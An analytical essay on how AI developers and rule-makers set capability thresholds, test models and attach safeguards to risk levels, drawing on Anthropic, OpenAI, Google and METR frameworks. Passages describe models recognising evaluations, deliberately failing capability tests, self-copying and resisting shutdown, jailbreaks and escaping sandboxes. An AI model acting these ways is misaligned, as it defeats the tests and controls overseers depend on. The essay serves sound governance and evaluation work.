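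The same numbers give the point at which safeguards become necessary. Without any, a model may add at most 0.05 successes per 100 attempts, so the line falls at a success rate of 0.15%. More generally, let p₀ be the success rate without AI, N the number of attempts a year, T the tolerable increase in outbreaks and s the share of added successes that safeguards prevent. The highest acceptable success rate, measured with the safeguards off, is

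p₀ + T / (N × (1 − s))

| Added successes that safeguards prevent | Highest acceptable success rate without safeguards |
|---|---|
| None | 0.15% |
| 50% | 0.2% |
| 87.5% | 0.5% |
| 95% | 1.1% |

A rule-maker could turn this table into a graded scheme. Models below 0.15% would need no special safeguards. Those between 0.15% and 0.5% would need safeguards that prevent at least 87.5% of added successes, and those between 0.5% and 1.1% would need safeguards that prevent at least 95%. A developer with a model above 1.1% would have to either show that its safeguards prevent more than 95% or keep the model off the market.

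These lines would be difficult to apply. Researchers would need roughly 78,000 attempts with the model and as many without it to distinguish a success rate of 0.15% from one of 0.1% by the usual statistical standards. Nobody could run an experiment that large, and it would be wrong to try with a deadly pathogen. The rule-maker would have to translate the line into something testers can measure, such as how many novices complete the hardest laboratory steps using harmless materials, and that translation adds uncertainty.

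The line also moves when circumstances change. If the number of attempts rose to 300 a year, the line would fall from 0.15% to about 0.117%, and a model that had needed no safeguards might then need them. Caputo and colleagues recommend reassessing released models when, for example, a skilled new group of attackers appears or someone finds a new way around the safeguards.

Several developers share the tolerable total of 0.05. If attackers can choose among five models, they will probably choose the least protected, so one careless company could use up the whole amount. Caputo and colleagues point out that discussion tends to focus on each company's own procedures, although society bears the combined risk from all of them.

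### Risk tiers and intolerable risk

*Risk Tiers* came out of a meeting that the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative held with experts from government, industry, universities and civil society. Caputo and colleagues define a risk tier by expected harm rather than capability, in the form "X% chance of Y harm". In their illustration, an 85% chance of a fairly insignificant harm and a 1% chance of a serious one might both be acceptable, while a 95% chance of the first and a 5% chance of the second might both be unacceptable. The number of tiers and their cutoffs depend partly on how much risk society will tolerate.

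They think cyberattack is a good place to start using numbers. Poorly defended systems will probably be breached before well-defended ones, so minor harms should appear before major ones, and organisations already report many attacks. Loss of control is much harder to quantify because the possible outcomes vary widely.

Where numbers are impossible, Caputo and colleagues would grade by scenario. The full scenario marks the top tier, and partial versions mark lower ones. For instance, if the full scenario is a model copying itself to outside computers and then resisting shutdown, copying itself without resisting might count as a lower tier. If scenarios don't work either, they would grade by capability.

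Raman and colleagues, at the University of California, Berkeley, focus on one line, where a risk becomes intolerable. They want it at a "substantial" increase in risk, to leave a margin before the increase becomes "severe". For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, a model crosses the line if it is substantially more useful to an attacker than scientific papers, technical manuals and internet archives. To prevent a model from copying itself, they would put the line several levels earlier. For models whose weights the developer will post online, they suggest stopping about halfway to the ability of a human expert, because users can remove the safeguards.

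They don't want the line set so low that any detectable increase crosses it. A careful tester can find a real effect that is too small to matter, and a rule that punished developers for finding such effects would encourage careless testing. Small increases should lead to more tests instead.

Raman and colleagues also discuss how to handle an uncertain estimate. Suppose testers put the success rate in the outbreak example at 0.13%, with a confidence interval from 0.11% to 0.2%. The central estimate is below the 0.15% line, but the upper end is above it. They describe applying the threshold to either figure, and advise collecting more data when the interval overlaps the line. They would also draw the line earlier for biological threats than for cyberattacks, since defenders can patch software more quickly and cheaply than they can build physical protection against a pathogen.

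Sceptics object that such numbers are too uncertain to base rules on. In the outbreak example, if the number of attempts could be anywhere from 30 to 300, the increase in success rate that the public could tolerate ranges from 0.17 percentage points down to 0.017. A company could pick an assumption that kept its model below the line, and the result would still look scientific.

Caputo and colleagues accept part of this, which is why they offer scenarios as an alternative. Raman and colleagues reply that thresholds should be "good, not perfect", and that rule-makers should choose the safer option when evidence is limited. They also observe that setting a capability threshold already involves an implicit judgement about tolerable risk. On the numbers above, a company that required no safeguards until a model reached a 0.5% success rate would be accepting up to 0.4 extra outbreaks a year, even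 if no one there had calculated the figure.

That last reply is persuasive, but it has limits. A calculation that could be wrong by a factor of ten can still show that a proposed line is far too high, or that the number of attackers matters more than another round of tests. It can't justify two lines that differ by a factor of two, which is another reason to have few levels.

A separate objection is that no calculation can establish what is tolerable. If each outbreak killed 10,000 people, an extra 0.05 outbreaks a year would mean 500 more deaths a year on average. Some people would accept that if the same models sped up medical research enough to save more than 500 lives a year. Others would refuse to accept some people's deaths in exchange for curing other people.

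Both groups of researchers agree that setting these limits is a political choice. Caputo and colleagues want governments and public deliberation to settle it, perhaps informed by surveys of the people affected or evidence about the risks people already accept. Raman and colleagues add that damage a rich country could afford to repair might be catastrophic in a poorer one, so a limit that suits one population may not suit another.

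Raman and colleagues allow regulators to weigh benefits below the intolerable line but not above it. Caputo and colleagues think a model's benefits might sometimes justify releasing it even at a high risk tier, but they would leave benefits out until researchers can measure them better. Views about benefits still affect where an absolute limit is set, because people who expect great benefits from AI will probably want it higher.

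The political objection counts more against letting companies choose the number in private than against having a number. The public can judge a number more easily than a verbal description. OpenAI rates a model High in biology if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance", and few voters could say whether that is too much, but most people would have an opinion about one extra deadly outbreak every 20 years.

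## Deciding which level a system has reached

Once a rule-maker has defined the levels, someone has to determine which one each model has reached. Sometimes this is easy. A chess program can't help anyone make a pathogen, for example, and confirming that doesn't take a two-month laboratory study. Developers therefore start with quick tests and run longer ones only when the quick results are inconclusive.

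### Screening tests

METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for companies whose models are not yet among the most capable, describes how to screen a model with benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks. The company tests its model on general subjects and on the areas it worries about. One suggested benchmark has multiple-choice questions about laboratory procedures, on which human experts score 79%. The company sets its cutoffs well below the scores of experts and of leading models from early 2024. If the model stays below every cutoff and has had no special training on chemical or biological data, the company can treat it as not posing a catastrophic risk. Otherwise, the company runs fuller tests.

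A low score is good evidence that a model is too weak to be dangerous. But answering questions about a laboratory procedure is much easier than carrying it out, so a high score is poor evidence of danger.

Developers also use screening to decide whether a new version needs a fresh assessment. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), a model needed comprehensive testing if it was "notably more capable" than the last model tested that way. That meant either an improvement equivalent to a fourfold increase in effective compute, or six months of accumulated gains from better prompts, tools and fine-tuning (further training of an already trained model).

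### Fuller tests

In the fuller tests, a company picks tasks that a model would need to be able to do to be dangerous, and tries to show that its model can't do them. Under METR's template, the company should try as hard to get the model to succeed as a criminal who had stolen the weights would. It might retrain the model to attempt harmful tasks, connect it to useful tools or have several copies work together. Anthropic likewise tested models without their safety training, because a model that refuses to answer will fail a test about weapons even if it could have answered every question correctly.

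The result also depends on the pass mark. Under Anthropic's 2023 *Responsible Scaling Policy, Version 1.0*, a model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten tries, because the company expected that a 10% success rate could easily be improved. Each try could cost up to about $1,000, roughly the price of eight hours of a human expert's time. A model that succeeds on 10% of tries has about a 65% chance of passing under this rule, but only a 10% chance if testers give it a single try.

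A model may have an ability that even a thorough test fails to bring out. Anthropic acknowledged in 2023 that nobody could establish an upper limit on what a model can do. Testers can also overlook a route to harm, so the company later required a convincing case that no untested route carried a substantial risk.

### Expert red-teaming

Experts can question a model freely, follow up on its answers and recognise a dangerous idea that no prepared test would contain. In *Foundation models may exhibit staged progression in novel CBRN threat disclosure* (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), Esvelt (2025) had a rare chance to measure how much the questioner matters. He had helped write a 299-page report on a possible biological threat, and the models he tested had finished training before it was published.

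Esvelt proposes four levels, which he calls stages, based on who could get a model to explain such a threat:

1. Nobody can, including an expert who already knows about the threat.
2. An expert who already knows about it can.
3. An expert who doesn't know about it can.
4. An unskilled person can.

Twelve people with graduate training in biology, none of whom knew about the threat, spent an hour answering questions about it. Ten used Claude Sonnet 3.5 and web search, and two used only web search. Esvelt then questioned Sonnet and a smaller model, Haiku 3.5, trying not to give hints, and had each summarise its conclusions.

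| Source of the answers | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Ten biologists with Sonnet (average) | 28 |
| Two biologists with web search only (average) | 43 |
| A 2010 magazine article, for comparison | 36 |
| Sonnet, questioned by Esvelt | 80 |
| Haiku, questioned by Esvelt | 5 |

On this evidence, Haiku was at the first level and Sonnet at the second. Esvelt argues that the middle levels could give early warning. If an informed expert can get a model to explain a threat, the model's developer may still have time to add safeguards before a later model explains it to people who didn't know about it.

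The gap between Sonnet and Haiku is large enough to suggest a real difference in ability. The gap between Esvelt and the ten biologists is harder to interpret, because he knew the right answers and may have unintentionally steered the model towards them. Sonnet also helped grade the answers. No model in the study reached the third or fourth level, so there is no evidence about how long a developer would have between levels. Esvelt calls the experiment a case study and warns that a new model could jump from the first level to the third.

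The test is also hard to repeat. The report came out in December 2024, so newer models may have learned about the threat in training. Each new version of the test needs another unpublished threat and an expert willing to discuss it with a developer under tight security.

### Trials with people

The most direct way to measure uplift is to give the model to some people, withhold it from others and compare how they do.

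Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran the largest published trial of this kind in a physical laboratory. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave them eight weeks of four-hour sessions to complete five tasks. Together, the tasks represented the work of producing a virus from its genetic sequence, though the participants made only a type of virus not known to cause disease. They got safety training but no instructions, so they had to find methods and choose materials themselves.

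The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The companies' filters for dangerous requests were off. The staff who assessed the work didn't know who had used AI.

| Outcome | With AI models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% (4 people) | 6.6% (5 people) |
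| Completed the cell culture task | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Forecast for the three core tasks | 27% | 12% |

Neither difference was statistically significant. After seeing how few people had finished, the researchers pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made a person 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical one. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62 times, so AI could have more than doubled the chance of success or cut it by about a quarter. People with AI also tended to get further through the procedures, even when they didn't finish.

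Because so few people completed the core tasks, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, so it is weak evidence that the models gave no uplift. It is much stronger evidence against the forecasters' expectation that about 21 of the 77 people with AI would finish.

The study also shows that benchmarks can mislead. The models had done very well on written biology tests, yet participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Perhaps people learn to handle living cells better by watching than by reading. Participants may also have used the models badly, since 40% of those with access never uploaded an image. But people who used the models more did no better at cell culture, which suggests that more use would not have helped much. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

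A null result like this becomes outdated quickly, because later models may give more help and people get better at using AI. The trial started in June 2025 with the models of that month, and GPT-5 arrived in August, when the participants had only about two weeks left. By the time the paper came out in February 2026, developers had released more capable models. Anthropic reported the same problem that month with a laboratory trial it had supported. A positive result stays relevant longer, because if one model gives novices a lot of help, its successors probably will too.

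### Weighing the evidence

Someone then has to judge the results. Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, staff wrote a report arguing that a model was far enough below the threshold, and the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy decided whether the argument was good enough. In October 2024, the company had stopped relying on tests fixed in advance. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) explains in its change log that such tests could miss new risks or trigger too early, and that the best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one in advance.

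Judgement is necessary partly because every test makes mistakes. Suppose reviewers think there is a 20% chance that a new model has reached a level. Their test has a sensitivity of 90%, meaning that it detects 90% of models that have reached the level. It also has a specificity of 90%, meaning that it clears 90% of models that haven't. Among 1,000 such models, the results would be:

| | Level reached | Level not reached | Total |
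|---|---|---|---|
| Positive test | 180 | 80 | 260 |
| Negative test | 20 | 720 | 740 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

After a positive result, the probability that the model has reached the level is 180 out of 260, or 69%. Nearly a third of positive results are false alarms because models below the level are much more common. After a negative result, the probability is 20 out of 740, or about 3%.

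These figures depend on the starting estimate. If reviewers had started at 60%, a negative result would leave a 14% chance that the model had reached the level. A negative result on the same test therefore becomes less reassuring as models get closer to the level.

### Acting when a level cannot be ruled out

Safeguards can be worth adding even when a negative test leaves only a 3% chance that a model has reached the level. Suppose they cost $10 million, and releasing such a model without them would cause $1 billion of harm on average. The expected harm from going without safeguards is then about $30 million, so the developer should add them. On these figures, they are worth having whenever the probability is above 1%.

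A second negative result would reduce the probability to about 0.3%, low enough to do without them, but only if the two tests' errors are independent. If the same team failed to bring out the ability both times, the second test would add little.

This is why Anthropic treated a model as over the threshold unless it could show otherwise, and METR's template has a similar rule. In version 2.2, Anthropic expected that there might be a long period when it could neither show that a model was close to a threshold nor rule it out. Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 on this basis, but could relax them if it later concluded the model was below the threshold.

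Under this rule, poor tests can keep a harmless model under strict safeguards for a long time, and those safeguards will block some customers' legitimate questions. The rule also gives outsiders little reason to act. Anthropic found that its own uncertainty was a weak argument for persuading governments and other companies to take precautions.

The rule also works best when safeguards are cheap. If the safeguards in the example cost $500 million, perhaps because the developer had to cancel a release, they would be worthwhile only if the probability were above 50%. A positive test would justify them, but failing to rule out the level would not. A larger possible disaster would lower that threshold again.

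### Safety margins

Developers test only from time to time, and a model can improve a great deal between tests. Tests therefore have to be designed so that a model triggers them before it reaches the next capability level.

Anthropic's 2023 policy had the clearest arithmetic. The company tested after every fourfold increase in effective compute and aimed for its tests to trigger at a sixth of the effective compute it considered dangerous. Suppose a dangerous ability appears at 60 units, so the test triggers at 10. A model just below 10 passes and can grow to almost 40 before the next test, still below 60. With only a threefold margin, the test would trigger at 20, and a model just below that could reach almost 80 before the next one. The margin has to be larger than the growth between tests, with some room for training that continues during testing.

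Anthropic also tested every three months, to catch improvements from fine-tuning and tools. When it dropped the sixfold margin in October 2024, it lengthened the interval to six months. Testing every three months had forced teams to put frequency ahead of thorough tests and better methods. Under version 3.4, from July 2026, the company publishes a report on its models' risks every three to six months. It adds a separate analysis if it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has analysed.

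A fixed number of months between tests gives less protection when progress speeds up. If effective compute grows ninefold a year, it grows threefold in six months, which a sixfold margin would cover. If the rate of progress doubled, effective compute would grow 81-fold a year and ninefold in six months, and a model could exceed the margin before its next test. Developers would then have to test more often or widen the margin.

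Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026), Google DeepMind's alert thresholds should trigger when a model might reach a critical level before its next full assessment. Staff can base the thresholds on expert opinion as well as test results. If progress makes the margin between a threshold and the critical level too small, they may test more often or adjust the threshold. This is more flexible than a fixed multiple, but outsiders would find it harder to check whether the margin is wide enough.

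### Precursor capabilities

Companies can also get early warning by testing for simpler abilities that a model needs before it can have a dangerous one. For example, a model that loses track of its work after an hour can't run a month-long cyberattack by itself. Pistillo (2025), in *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'*, calls these simpler abilities "precursory capabilities". He wants standards bodies to agree on a list of them for each major danger, so that companies test for the same things and outsiders can compare the results.

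Under version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic checked whether a model could by itself do a wide range of software tasks that would each take a person two to eight hours. If it couldn't, the company considered that enough to rule out its two thresholds for automated AI research. If it could, Anthropic would start testing for those thresholds directly and aim to have stronger security in place or nearly in place.

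Testing for a precursor ability is more useful for ruling out a danger than for confirming it, because a model with the precursor may still lack several other abilities needed to cause harm. In 2023, Anthropic planned to require stricter safeguards once a model showed early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help. A year later, it decided that this ability, at the level it had first considered, didn't justify those safeguards, and treated it only as a reason for more testing.

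A precursor can also fail to give warning. The simpler ability and the dangerous one may first appear in the same model, much as a model might skip one of Esvelt's levels. Or the dangerous ability may not require the supposed precursor, because a tool can supply the missing skill. A model that is bad at arithmetic can still do engineering calculations with a calculator.

### How tests go wrong

A test becomes saturated when nearly every new model passes it. Anthropic said in February 2026 that its models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly. It could therefore no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the passes didn't show that the risk was high. Suppose the specificity of the test in the earlier example fell from 90% to 30% because so many harmless models passed. A positive result would then raise the probability only from 20% to 24%, so the test would hardly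 be worth running.

Weak elicitation causes the opposite error, in which testers miss an ability the model has. If the test's sensitivity fell from 90% to 50%, a negative result would leave a 12% chance that the model had reached the level, instead of 3%. Esvelt's study suggests how easily this can happen. Most of the biologists accepted Sonnet's first answers, some of which were wrong, while he kept asking it to give examples and reconsider its answers.

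Better tools can also make a test result out of date. Hong and colleagues point to specialised biology systems, released since their trial, that make far fewer errors in analysing genetic sequences and writing laboratory procedures. Anthropic tried to allow for improvements that a moderately well-funded group could make, but admitted they were very difficult to estimate. Developers can partly address this problem by retesting released models. Under Anthropic's 2023 policy, if a released model proved able to pass a test it had failed, the company would stop offering the model to new customers while assessing the danger.

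Models that recognise tests are a newer problem. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models transcripts from tests and from real use, and asked which were which. Depending on the model, it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one 76% to 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The newest model did best in each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families.

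Models also seem to notice tests without being asked. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites a developer's report of internal signs of test recognition on about 26% of the problems in one coding benchmark, compared with under 1% of real conversations. Reading what a model writes isn't enough to detect this. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that models very rarely mentioned being tested, and treats that rate as a minimum for how often they noticed, because a model may notice without saying so.

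Researchers disagree about how much a model's behaviour changes when it recognises a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites experiments in which the effect differed between models in size and direction. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which models that said they were being tested behaved much the same as usual. The same paper also mentions an outside evaluator who declined to judge whether a model was well behaved because the model seemed to recognise the test.

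Capability tests are probably less exposed to this problem than propensity tests, because a model can't fake a skill it lacks, although it might cheat if it knows how the test works. The greater worry for capability levels is that a model could fail on purpose and be assigned a lower level than it should. Training the model directly on the task, as METR's template suggests, should make it harder for the model to keep failing on purpose.

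Evidence from ordinary work can also help. To judge how close its models are to automating AI research, Google DeepMind may look at both test results and how much the models have sped up its own research. It reasons that no outside group is likely to put much more effort into AI research than it does, so its own results should be close to the most anyone could get from the models.

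## Attaching requirements to each level

Suppose a developer concludes that its new model could help a novice make a known pathogen. A customer might ask the model for that help, a thief might copy the weights, or an employee might misuse an internal version without filters. These threats need different safeguards and become possible at different times. A thief can steal the weights months before the model has any customers, and filters on customers' conversations would not prevent that.

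### Development, internal use and release

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, divides a model's life into three periods. During research, the company contains models in sandboxes (isolated computing environments). Once employees start using a model, the company tests whether it behaves as intended and monitors it closely. At release, the company protects against misuse and misalignment on a much larger scale.

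In its 2025 framework, OpenAI made the timing of safeguards depend on the level. If a model is High, the company must have effective safeguards before deploying it, and must protect it from theft while still developing it. If a model is Critical, the company also needs safeguards against severe harm during development, even if it never plans to release the model. For cyberattack, the rules work out like this:

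| Level | During development | Internal use | Release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below High | Nothing specific to cyberattack | Nothing specific | Nothing specific |
| High | Security controls against theft | Safeguards against a misaligned model, before large-scale use | Safeguards against misuse |
| Critical | Stop until OpenAI has specified strong enough safeguards, then apply them | Same safeguards already working | Same safeguards already working |

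The earlier deadline for Critical models makes sense because a Critical model can break into well-defended systems without human help. It could do serious damage from inside the laboratory, and OpenAI lists its own infrastructure among the possible targets. A High model mainly lets attackers carry out more attacks of existing kinds, so most of its danger comes after release.

Requirements at the same level also differ between domains. In biology, a High model needs protection against theft and misuse, but the framework has no separate rule for large-scale internal use. It has one for cyberattack, because a model that could get past sandboxes and monitoring would weaken OpenAI's control over every other risk. For AI self-improvement, a High model needs only the security controls. The worry there is that research will speed up faster than safety work, and filtering customers' questions would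 not help much with that.

Safeguards during development can be expensive. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes monitoring that OpenAI now requires when it trains its strongest models by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. The monitoring checks every token (a word or part of a word) and should raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity. It adds roughly 20% to the computing needed, or about $20 million on a run that would otherwise cost $100 million. That expense is easy to justify for a model that might break into a power company, but would be a waste for a chess program.

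### What ASL-3 protects against

Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards are an example of a full set of safeguards for one level. The company designed them mainly for models that could help novices make weapons of mass destruction. The table combines the 2025 requirements with Anthropic's July 2026 summary.

| Protection | What it guards against |
|---|---|
| Filters on requests and replies | People seeking help with a weapon, including through jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safety training) |
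| Vetting and access controls for trusted users | Impostors who want the exemptions that legitimate scientists get |
| Red-teaming, rewards for reporting jailbreaks, and intelligence about attackers | Weaknesses that the company hasn't yet found |
| Fast repairs, with referral to the police where appropriate | A jailbreak that works for long enough to help someone finish a weapon |
| Encryption, physical security and limits on access to the weights | Theft by outsiders and by most employees |
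| Checks on hardware and software suppliers | Components that an attacker has tampered with |
| Network monitoring and traps | Intruders who have already got in |

To meet the deployment half of the standard, Anthropic had to show that realistic attackers were highly unlikely to consistently get seriously dangerous help, so an occasional leaked answer did not automatically mean failure. This tolerance is reasonable for biological weapons, since a novice would need many correct answers over weeks or months, but it would be too lenient for a danger where an attacker needed only one answer.

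The security half is meant to stop thieves including criminal gangs, terrorist groups, corporate spies and state hackers who attack many targets at once. Anthropic expected this to require 5–10% of its employees to work on security or closely related tasks. It left out state programmes that target the company specifically, and about ten other groups with similar resources, because further testing should confirm that the model would add little to the harm they could already do.

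In May 2025 Anthropic also excluded employees who have, or can request, access to systems that process the weights. The company argued that the biological danger depends on large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that a widely shared jailbreak was more likely to cause this than a theft. It also pointed out that few employees could steal the weights. But a single employee who posted the weights online would give a large number of people an unguarded model, so the argument holds only if such a leak is very unlikely.

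### Security levels for model weights

Anthropic's standard draws on *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from RAND, an American research institute. RAND's five security levels are based on the strongest attacker that a company's defences could probably stop.

| Security level | Attackers it should stop | What they might spend on one operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Up to $1,000 over several days |
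| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | Up to $10,000 over several weeks |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Up to $1 million over several months |
| SL4 | Ordinary operations by leading state hacking agencies | Up to $10 million over a year |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Up to $1 billion over several years |

ASL-3 security is roughly comparable to SL3, although Anthropic excludes some of the insiders that SL3 covers. For models that help create novel chemical or biological weapons, or that automate AI research, Anthropic recommends that developers reach something like SL4. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research centre GovAI, reports that Holden Karnofsky, who led the writing of that version, says SL5 security isn't currently possible.

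To choose a security level, a rule-maker can ask who would gain most from stealing the model. A model that only teaches novices to make known weapons is of little use to a government with its own weapons scientists, so defences against criminals and terrorists may be enough. A model that can do the work of a whole AI laboratory would be valuable to any government, so a company could need SL4 for it even if customers could do little harm with it.

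### Grading access

A developer can also lower risk by limiting who may use a model. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* proposes three tiers in which access narrows as capability rises:

| | AI for learning | AI for exploration | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended users | Students and the public | Researchers and businesses | Vetted organisations |
| Capability | Deliberately limited | Substantial, but below the frontier | At or near the frontier |
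| Identity checks | None needed | Registration, with stricter checks as capability rises | Full identification and logging |
| Weights | Public | Public or restricted | Not public |

A system's tier depends on its capability, its autonomy, how serious a failure would be in its field, and its purpose and safety record. The system goes into the highest tier that any of these four factors indicates. A model that works for long periods with authority to act in the outside world can therefore move up a tier even if its test scores are modest, and a developer can't lower the tier by describing a powerful model as a study aid. If the developer can't show that the system's safeguards survive attempts to remove them, the system gets the narrowest access its tier allows or moves up a tier.

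The scheme keeps frontier weights private because a developer can't monitor, repair or withdraw a downloaded copy. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* cites an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B with less than $200 of computing. Anthropic warned that a model with public weights might never pass the red-teaming tests for ASL-3. Any level that requires working filters or reliable refusals therefore probably rules out public release of a model's weights.

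The access tiers place any system offered for operational use in aviation in the top tier, so a simple program that schedules cabin cleaning could face the same restrictions as a model that finds flaws in flight software. The word "frontier" is also a problem because the frontier moves, but a model that can help a terrorist today will be just as helpful in three years, when much better models exist. The proposal partly deals with this by giving the most weight to tests of dangerous abilities when separating the upper two tiers.

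Developers can avoid some of this bluntness by giving different people different access to the same model. Anthropic exempts some trusted users from its filters, so a vaccine laboratory could get answers that the public can't. OpenAI's possible safeguards include identity checks, limits on use and gradual release to wider groups. Vetting keeps out strangers but not trusted people who turn out to be dangerous. The FBI concluded that a scientist at a US Army laboratory mailed the anthrax letters that killed five Americans in 2001, and he would presumably have passed most checks.

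### Starting early enough

Suppose a company expects to release its first model at the next level nine months after reaching the present one, and the safeguards for the next level take twelve months to build. Work on the safeguards has to start three months before the company reaches the present level. If the company waits until it reaches that level, the new model will be ready three months before its safeguards.

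More generally, let g be the gap between levels, b the time needed to build the safeguards, and e how long before release they have to be working. Counting from the day the company reaches the present level, work must start at

g − b − e

A negative answer means that work has to start before that day.

| Gap between levels | Time to build | Needed before release | When to start |
|---|---|---|---|
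| 9 months | 6 months | 0 months | 3 months after reaching the present level |
| 9 months | 12 months | 0 months | 3 months before |
| 9 months | 12 months | 3 months | 6 months before |
| 4.5 months | 12 months | 3 months | 10.5 months before |

The third row shows the effect of a rule like OpenAI's for Critical models, if the model reaches that level in training three months before release. In the last row, AI progress is also twice as fast. Forecasts of the gap are uncertain too. If the gap could be anywhere from six to twelve months, the start date in the second row could be anywhere from six months before the company reaches the present level to the day it does. A cautious company would plan for the earliest date.

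OpenAI promises to start work on safeguards when a system appears likely to cross a threshold, without waiting for a formal decision. Starting then is too late if the first sign comes from testing a nearly finished model and the safeguards take a year to build. In 2025 Anthropic promised to describe the safeguards for each threshold as soon as feasible, and at the latest before it trained or deployed a model that reached it. A company could meet that deadline and still leave its engineers no time to build the safeguards.

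Companies can also give themselves more time by slowing development. If tests showed that a model was only just below a threshold, Anthropic could limit further training until the stronger safeguards were ready. Starting work on safeguards early is usually less disruptive than holding back a finished model, but some of that work may be wasted if the danger turns out differently than expected. Better protection for the weights is less likely to be wasted than a filter designed for one route to a weapon, because protecting the weights helps against many dangers.

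### When safeguards are late, and when they can be relaxed

Under its 2025 policy, if the ASL-3 safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic could use temporary measures that gave the same assurance. It might block some answers, use a weaker model for dangerous subjects or move the weights to an isolated network. If that wasn't enough, the company would withdraw the model or, if the problem was security, delete the weights. It would also pause training of any equally capable or stronger model until it met the security standard. Anthropic expected to need these last measures rarely.

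A rule-maker should also say when requirements can be loosened. The simplest case is new evidence that a model is less dangerous than its developer thought. Requirements can also be loosened when society's defences improve, such as when a vaccine makes a known pathogen much less deadly, or for users such as vetted scientists, if other controls work as well for them as the usual ones.

Another developer's weaker safeguards are a more doubtful reason for a company to relax its own. OpenAI may lower its safeguards if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, acknowledge the change publicly, and remain more protective than the other developer.

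To see why this might be harmless, suppose OpenAI's safeguards prevent 95% of the successful attacks that a model would otherwise add, and a rival's equally capable model prevents only 50%. Most attackers would choose the rival's model. OpenAI could drop to 70% without adding much risk, and fewer of its legitimate customers would run into filters. If OpenAI's model were more capable, however, attackers might put up with its stronger filters, and lowering them would add significant risk. OpenAI's conditions don't require it to restore the old safeguards if the rival improves, which seems like an oversight.

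### Lists and arguments

Most of the requirements so far have been actions a developer must take. A rule-maker can instead require a safety case and let the developer decide which safeguards would make it convincing.

Suppose the rules for a level require refusal training and a filter. Of 1,000 dangerous requests, refusal training stops 90% and the filter would stop 95%. If the two fail independently, 100 requests get past the refusals and the filter misses only five of those. But if the 50 requests the filter would miss all get past the refusals too, 50 get through. The developer has met the requirements in both cases. To make a safety case, it would have to find out how often the same trick defeats both safeguards, and then argue that the number of requests getting through is acceptable.

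*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) ties each safety case to a particular context, so a developer would need a new safety case before moving a model from internal use to public sale. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) suggests that governments consider using safety cases to judge whether companies comply with future regulation.

OpenAI's 2025 framework comes close to this approach. To show that misuse is under control, the company can argue that users can't get dangerous help, that monitoring would catch them in time, or that only trustworthy people have access. Each claim needs its own evidence. OpenAI also stopped rerunning capability tests on the model with its safeguards on, a practice it called flawed. A model that refuses ordinary test questions may still answer them after a jailbreak, so a low score could be falsely reassuring.

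In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* extended the idea to training. The company wants structured safety documents before it continues any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. It treats full safety cases as an aspiration because the new abilities that emerge as models improve make it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report on the same guidelines, describes the procedures around the argument. A colleague from another team looks for flaws and writes a dissenting report, and any senior leader reviewing the case can veto the run. Training pauses automatically if nobody responds to a priority alert in time. These are fixed requirements, like those in a list, so an auditor can easily check whether the company followed them.

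### How Anthropic rewrote its policy

Anthropic moved in stages from listing controls to arguing that its safeguards are adequate. Its 2023 policy listed specific controls for each AI Safety Level it had defined. In October 2024, Anthropic made the ASL-3 requirements less prescriptive by describing the results the safeguards had to achieve, so that it could change its methods as it learned more.

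By May 2025 the policy had two thresholds for weapons and two for automated AI research. Anthropic expected the higher threshold in each pair to require ASL-4 safeguards. It said ASL-4 security would protect the weights from states, but left most of the details for a future update.

Version 3.0, from February 2026, dropped the tiers for future models. Anthropic still uses "ASL-3" for the protections it already has. For more capable models, Anthropic now considers a list of specific controls "overly rigid" and prefers to say what a developer should be able to argue and which attackers the argument should cover. The policy also separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. Version 3.4 sets them out side by side:

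| Threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for all frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| Known chemical or biological weapons | Keep ASL-3 protections or better | A strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Novel chemical or biological weapons | Apply protections at least as strong to more kinds of use | A similar argument that covers well-funded teams |
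| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | Report on the systems' abilities, tendencies and monitoring | A strong argument that the systems won't commit sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely |
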